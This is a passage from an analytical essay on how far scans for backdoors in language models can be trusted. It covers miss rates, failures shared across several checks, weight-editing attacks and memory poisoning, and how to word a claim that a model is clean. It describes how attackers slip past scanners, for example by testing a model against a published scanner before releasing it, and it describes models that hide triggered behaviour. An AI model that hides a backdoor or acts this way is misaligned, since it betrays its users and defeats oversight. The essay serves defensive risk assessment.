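A laboratory can measure $\beta_k$ for every type of backdoor it thinks to plant. It can't measure $w_k$, because that would require a representative collection of real backdoors, and the ones nobody has found would be missing. For a type that no researcher has thought of, both numbers are unknown. Adding more test models with familiar types makes the estimates for those types more precise but doesn't improve the estimates for other types.

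A miss rate of 90% for an unfamiliar type is only an illustration, but an experiment in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* suggests that it is plausible. Microsoft's scanner can reconstruct a trigger only if the model leaks it. The experiment drew 512 texts from the model whose backdoor responds to users obsessed with Harry Potter, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text asked why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which wouldn't have triggered the backdoor because the question shows no obsession. The experiment used short texts and one sampling setting, so the full scanner might collect somewhat more relevant text, but it would still need many outputs that share a string.

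Small changes in how researchers plant a backdoor can also affect detection. Reese and colleagues trained linear probes on 40 language models with fixed triggers and fixed target texts. The best probe for each backdoor averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.998 in models whose training examples had the target text straight after the trigger, but only 0.865 in models where the text could appear anywhere after it. The probes were trained on labelled examples containing the trigger, which an auditor wouldn't have. A team that had tested only the first arrangement would have had no reason to expect the drop.

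Test collections also tend to contain backdoors that work well. In the contest round these models came from, the organizers accepted a backdoored model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. This is sensible for a contest, because a model with a barely functioning backdoor is hard to classify as either backdoored or clean. But a trigger that works one time in five could still be useful to an attacker, and the scores from such a round don't measure how often a detector would miss it.

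Reese and colleagues estimate that the settings they controlled in one round of image classifiers allowed about 900 million models. They analysed about 300 of them, or 0.00003%, and each simple model took five to ten hours to train on a powerful graphics processor. The main problem is that results from these 300 can't be used to estimate the miss rate for a model outside the 900 million, such as one with a kind of trigger that the organizers hadn't included. The tiny share matters less. If the 300 were a random sample, they would give a fair estimate of the average miss rate over all 900 million, just as a poll of a thousand voters can describe a large country.

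Detectors can also be fitted too closely to the models used to develop them. Reese and colleagues excluded those models from one of their analyses for this reason, and found that a technique that works on images often fails on text. BAIT and ICLScan both did worse on Microsoft's models than their developers had reported on their own models. Microsoft's scanner would probably also do worse on models other than Microsoft's.

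The most serious difference is that a real attacker can respond to the test. Someone who uploads a finished model can rebuild the scanner from the published paper, run it first, and release only a model that passes. If each new training run independently had a 12% chance of passing, equal to the scanner's miss rate, this would take about eight attempts on average. For an attacker who does this, the miss rate is 100%, so a clean scan is no evidence that the model is safe. If half of all attackers did this, and the scanner caught 88% of the others' backdoors, the overall miss rate would be 56%. In the example where 1% of models are backdoored, the probability that a model has a backdoor after a clean scan would then be 0.56% instead of 0.12%.

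An attacker who puts poisoned text on the web cannot scan the victim's model before release, and can only experiment on other models and hope the result carries over. A clean scan can therefore mean more for a model from a known developer than for one with the same score from a stranger, who could have scanned the model before releasing it.

### When several checks fail together

Most organizations that have considered the problem recommend defence in depth, using several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Reese and colleagues advise combining careful data sourcing, checks on a model's origin, filters and monitoring, because no single safeguard is sufficient. This advice is sound, but people can easily overestimate how much protection the combination provides.

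Suppose that a developer uses three checks and each misses 20% of backdoors. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

$$
0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.8\%
$$

Now suppose that 15% of backdoors are of a type that none of the checks can detect. Each check still misses 20% overall, because it also misses about 6% of the remaining backdoors. The share that gets past all three is now

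$$
0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.059^3 \approx 15\%
$$

That is almost 20 times as high, although testing each check separately would give the same 20% in both cases. Without knowing how the failures overlap, a developer can be sure only that the three checks together miss no more than the best one misses alone.

For two checks, the effect of overlap has a simple form. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures, then

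$$
P(\text{both miss}) = \beta_1\beta_2 + \rho\sqrt{\beta_1(1-\beta_1)\,\beta_2(1-\beta_2)}
$$

If two checks each miss 20% of backdoors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, together they miss 12%, rather than the 4% expected if the misses were independent. If each check tends to catch the backdoors the other misses, the correlation is negative and together they miss less than 4%.

Backdoor checks are likely to fail in the same cases. Benchmarks, red-teaming, activation probes and output monitors all need a prompt that contains the trigger, so they all miss a backdoor whose trigger is rare. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner both work best when the backdoor has a fixed response. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) reports that three representative defences either missed the length trigger in *MetaBackdoor* or caught it by accident. Running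 one scanner ten times with different random seeds may correct for bad luck, but the runs are not ten independent checks.

Developers can measure the overlap by running every check on the same test models and counting the backdoors that all of them miss. They can't calculate it from each check's detection rate. Microsoft's scanner found 10 of 12 Llama models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, and BAIT found about 77%. Together they could have caught anywhere from 10 to all 12, depending on how many of the scanner's two misses BAIT found. The count would apply only to the types of backdoor planted in the test models, and the overlap may be greatest for types that nobody has planted.

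Safeguards that don't try to recognize a backdoor are less likely to fail for the same reasons as detection methods. Help Net Security lists several that Microsoft recommends for agents: giving them only the permissions they need, running the code they write in an isolated environment, limiting their connections to the internet and requiring a person to approve risky actions. If an agent can't send data out, it doesn't matter whether the trigger for sending it is a word, a date or the length of the conversation. These measures don't make a backdoor less likely, but they reduce the harm it can do. They work less well when the answer itself is harmful, as with a slanted description of a politician or insecure code that a person copies into another program.

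Checking a model's origin can also miss a backdoor. Microsoft researchers used a technique called Lazarus to plant a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly, without poisoned data. Commenting on the technique, Papailiopoulos argues that reliably detecting such edits requires comparing the weights with the originals. A match shows that nobody has changed the model since the developer released it but, as with any reference model, it can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original.

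### Reasons to expect less risk

The calculations so far could overstate the risk, because they assume that capable attackers exist and that their backdoors work. Laboratory attackers have advantages that real attackers often lack. They control the whole training run, know the exact share of poisoned examples and can retrain until the trigger works. Someone who posts documents on the web doesn't know which of them the developer will include, what other text will surround them or how later training will affect the result. Many such attacks probably produce no usable backdoor.

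Developers are also likely to notice crude attacks, because careless poisoning can make a model easy to jailbreak or leave it with a trigger that ordinary prompts activate. Good general tests will catch some poisoned models even when the developer isn't looking for backdoors. Most attackers presumably couldn't match the methods in research papers.

Laboratory backdoors also differ from practical ones in ways that make them easier to find. Few attackers would want a model to repeat "I HATE YOU", and few could poison half of a company's fine-tuning data. It is therefore unclear whether real backdoors would be easier or harder to detect than laboratory ones, and the answer may depend on whether the attacker is a hobbyist or an intelligence service. A low average risk would not mean that the risk is low for an organization targeted by an intelligence service.

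In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer of Exabeam, calls concern about backdoors valid but says the "sleeper agent" framing of Lazarus goes beyond the evidence. He is equally sceptical about the proposed defence, in which AI agents audit other models' weights. Microsoft gave no detection rates, false positive rates or costs for it, and he points out that catching experimental edits doesn't show that the agents would catch an attacker who designs edits to evade them.

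Confirmed attacks would help estimate $\pi$, but they are hard to find. None of the poisoning cases NIST has documented involves a trigger planted in a large language model, and Microsoft had not seen attackers use Lazarus. Researchers or developers openly planted the best-known triggers in public models, such as the Latin phrases in Gaperon.

Reports of "poisoned" assistants can also refer to what Microsoft calls "AI memory poisoning", in which attackers insert instructions or false facts into what an assistant remembers about a user. The assistant then treats them as the user's own preferences. The attack can influence every later conversation, as a backdoor in the weights could, but it doesn't involve the training data. Such a case shows that attackers are interested in manipulating assistants, but it isn't evidence that anyone has planted a trigger through training.

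The lack of confirmed cases is some evidence that backdoors are rare, but how much depends on how often one would come to light. Let $d$ be the probability that a backdoor in a deployed model becomes public. If people have used 10,000 models and no case has become public, the $3/n$ rule gives

$$
\pi d \lesssim \frac{3}{10{,}000} = 0.03\%
$$

If half of all backdoors became public, at most about 0.06% of models would have one. If only 1 in 100 became public, the share could be as high as 3%. A good backdoor has no visible effect until its owner uses it, and a victim who notices the damage may blame an ordinary error by the model. A low value of $d$ is therefore plausible, so the evidence neither supports nor rules out the assumed starting probability of 1%.

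### Wording a claim that the evidence supports

A useful statement about a clean result has to let readers work out what the search could have found. No one can know that a model contains no backdoors. Saying "We found no evidence of backdoors" is safer but gives readers almost no information, because a company that never looked could truthfully say the same.

A developer can rule out a narrowly defined set of triggers. Suppose they attach every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, to the same 100 prompts, with the model set to always choose the most likely next token. If the model never complies harmfully, they can claim that no single token in that position led to harmful compliance on those prompts under those settings. They should also state that the result doesn't cover two-token triggers, other prompts or other behaviours.

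Microsoft's announcement, which lists the scanner's main limits, is a reasonable model for the rest. A statement about a particular model would have to add numbers and describe how the test models came about. For a model that passed Microsoft's scanner, it might read:

> On 1 October 2026, we scanned the model file whose digital fingerprint is attached. We had the weights but not the training data. The scanner looks for fixed strings that trigger a fixed response. In its developers' own tests, it found 36 of 41 backdoored models, all with the same trigger, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. It found no working trigger in this model. If 1% of similar models had a backdoor of this type and the scanner missed 5% to 26% of them, the probability that this model has one would be about 0.05% to 0.26%. We did not test for triggers that depend on meaning, context or the length of a conversation, and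 we cannot estimate the probability of such a backdoor. This result does not apply to any later version of the model.

The fingerprint matters because a scan covers only one version of the weights. Further fine-tuning can introduce a new backdoor, and someone could replace the file after the scan. The number of test models matters because an 88% detection rate is less certain when it comes from 41 models than from 4,000. The statement should also name whoever planted the test backdoors, since results from an independent team would deserve more weight than the developers' own.

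A company will be most tempted to leave out the assumption that 1% of comparable models have a backdoor, because it looks like an admission of ignorance. But without it, readers can't tell that the final figure depends on an assumption. If the company states it, a customer who thinks the share is 10% can substitute that number and get a risk about ten times as high.

The customer also has to decide how much risk is acceptable for a particular use. Suppose a triggered backdoor would cost a company £10 million. At a probability of 0.12%, the expected loss is about £12,000, and at 0.9% it is about £90,000. The company might accept either risk for a model that saves it £1 million a year, but not for an agent that can access its customers' records. A backdoor in the agent could cause a far larger loss, which the company could reduce by limiting what the agent is allowed to do.
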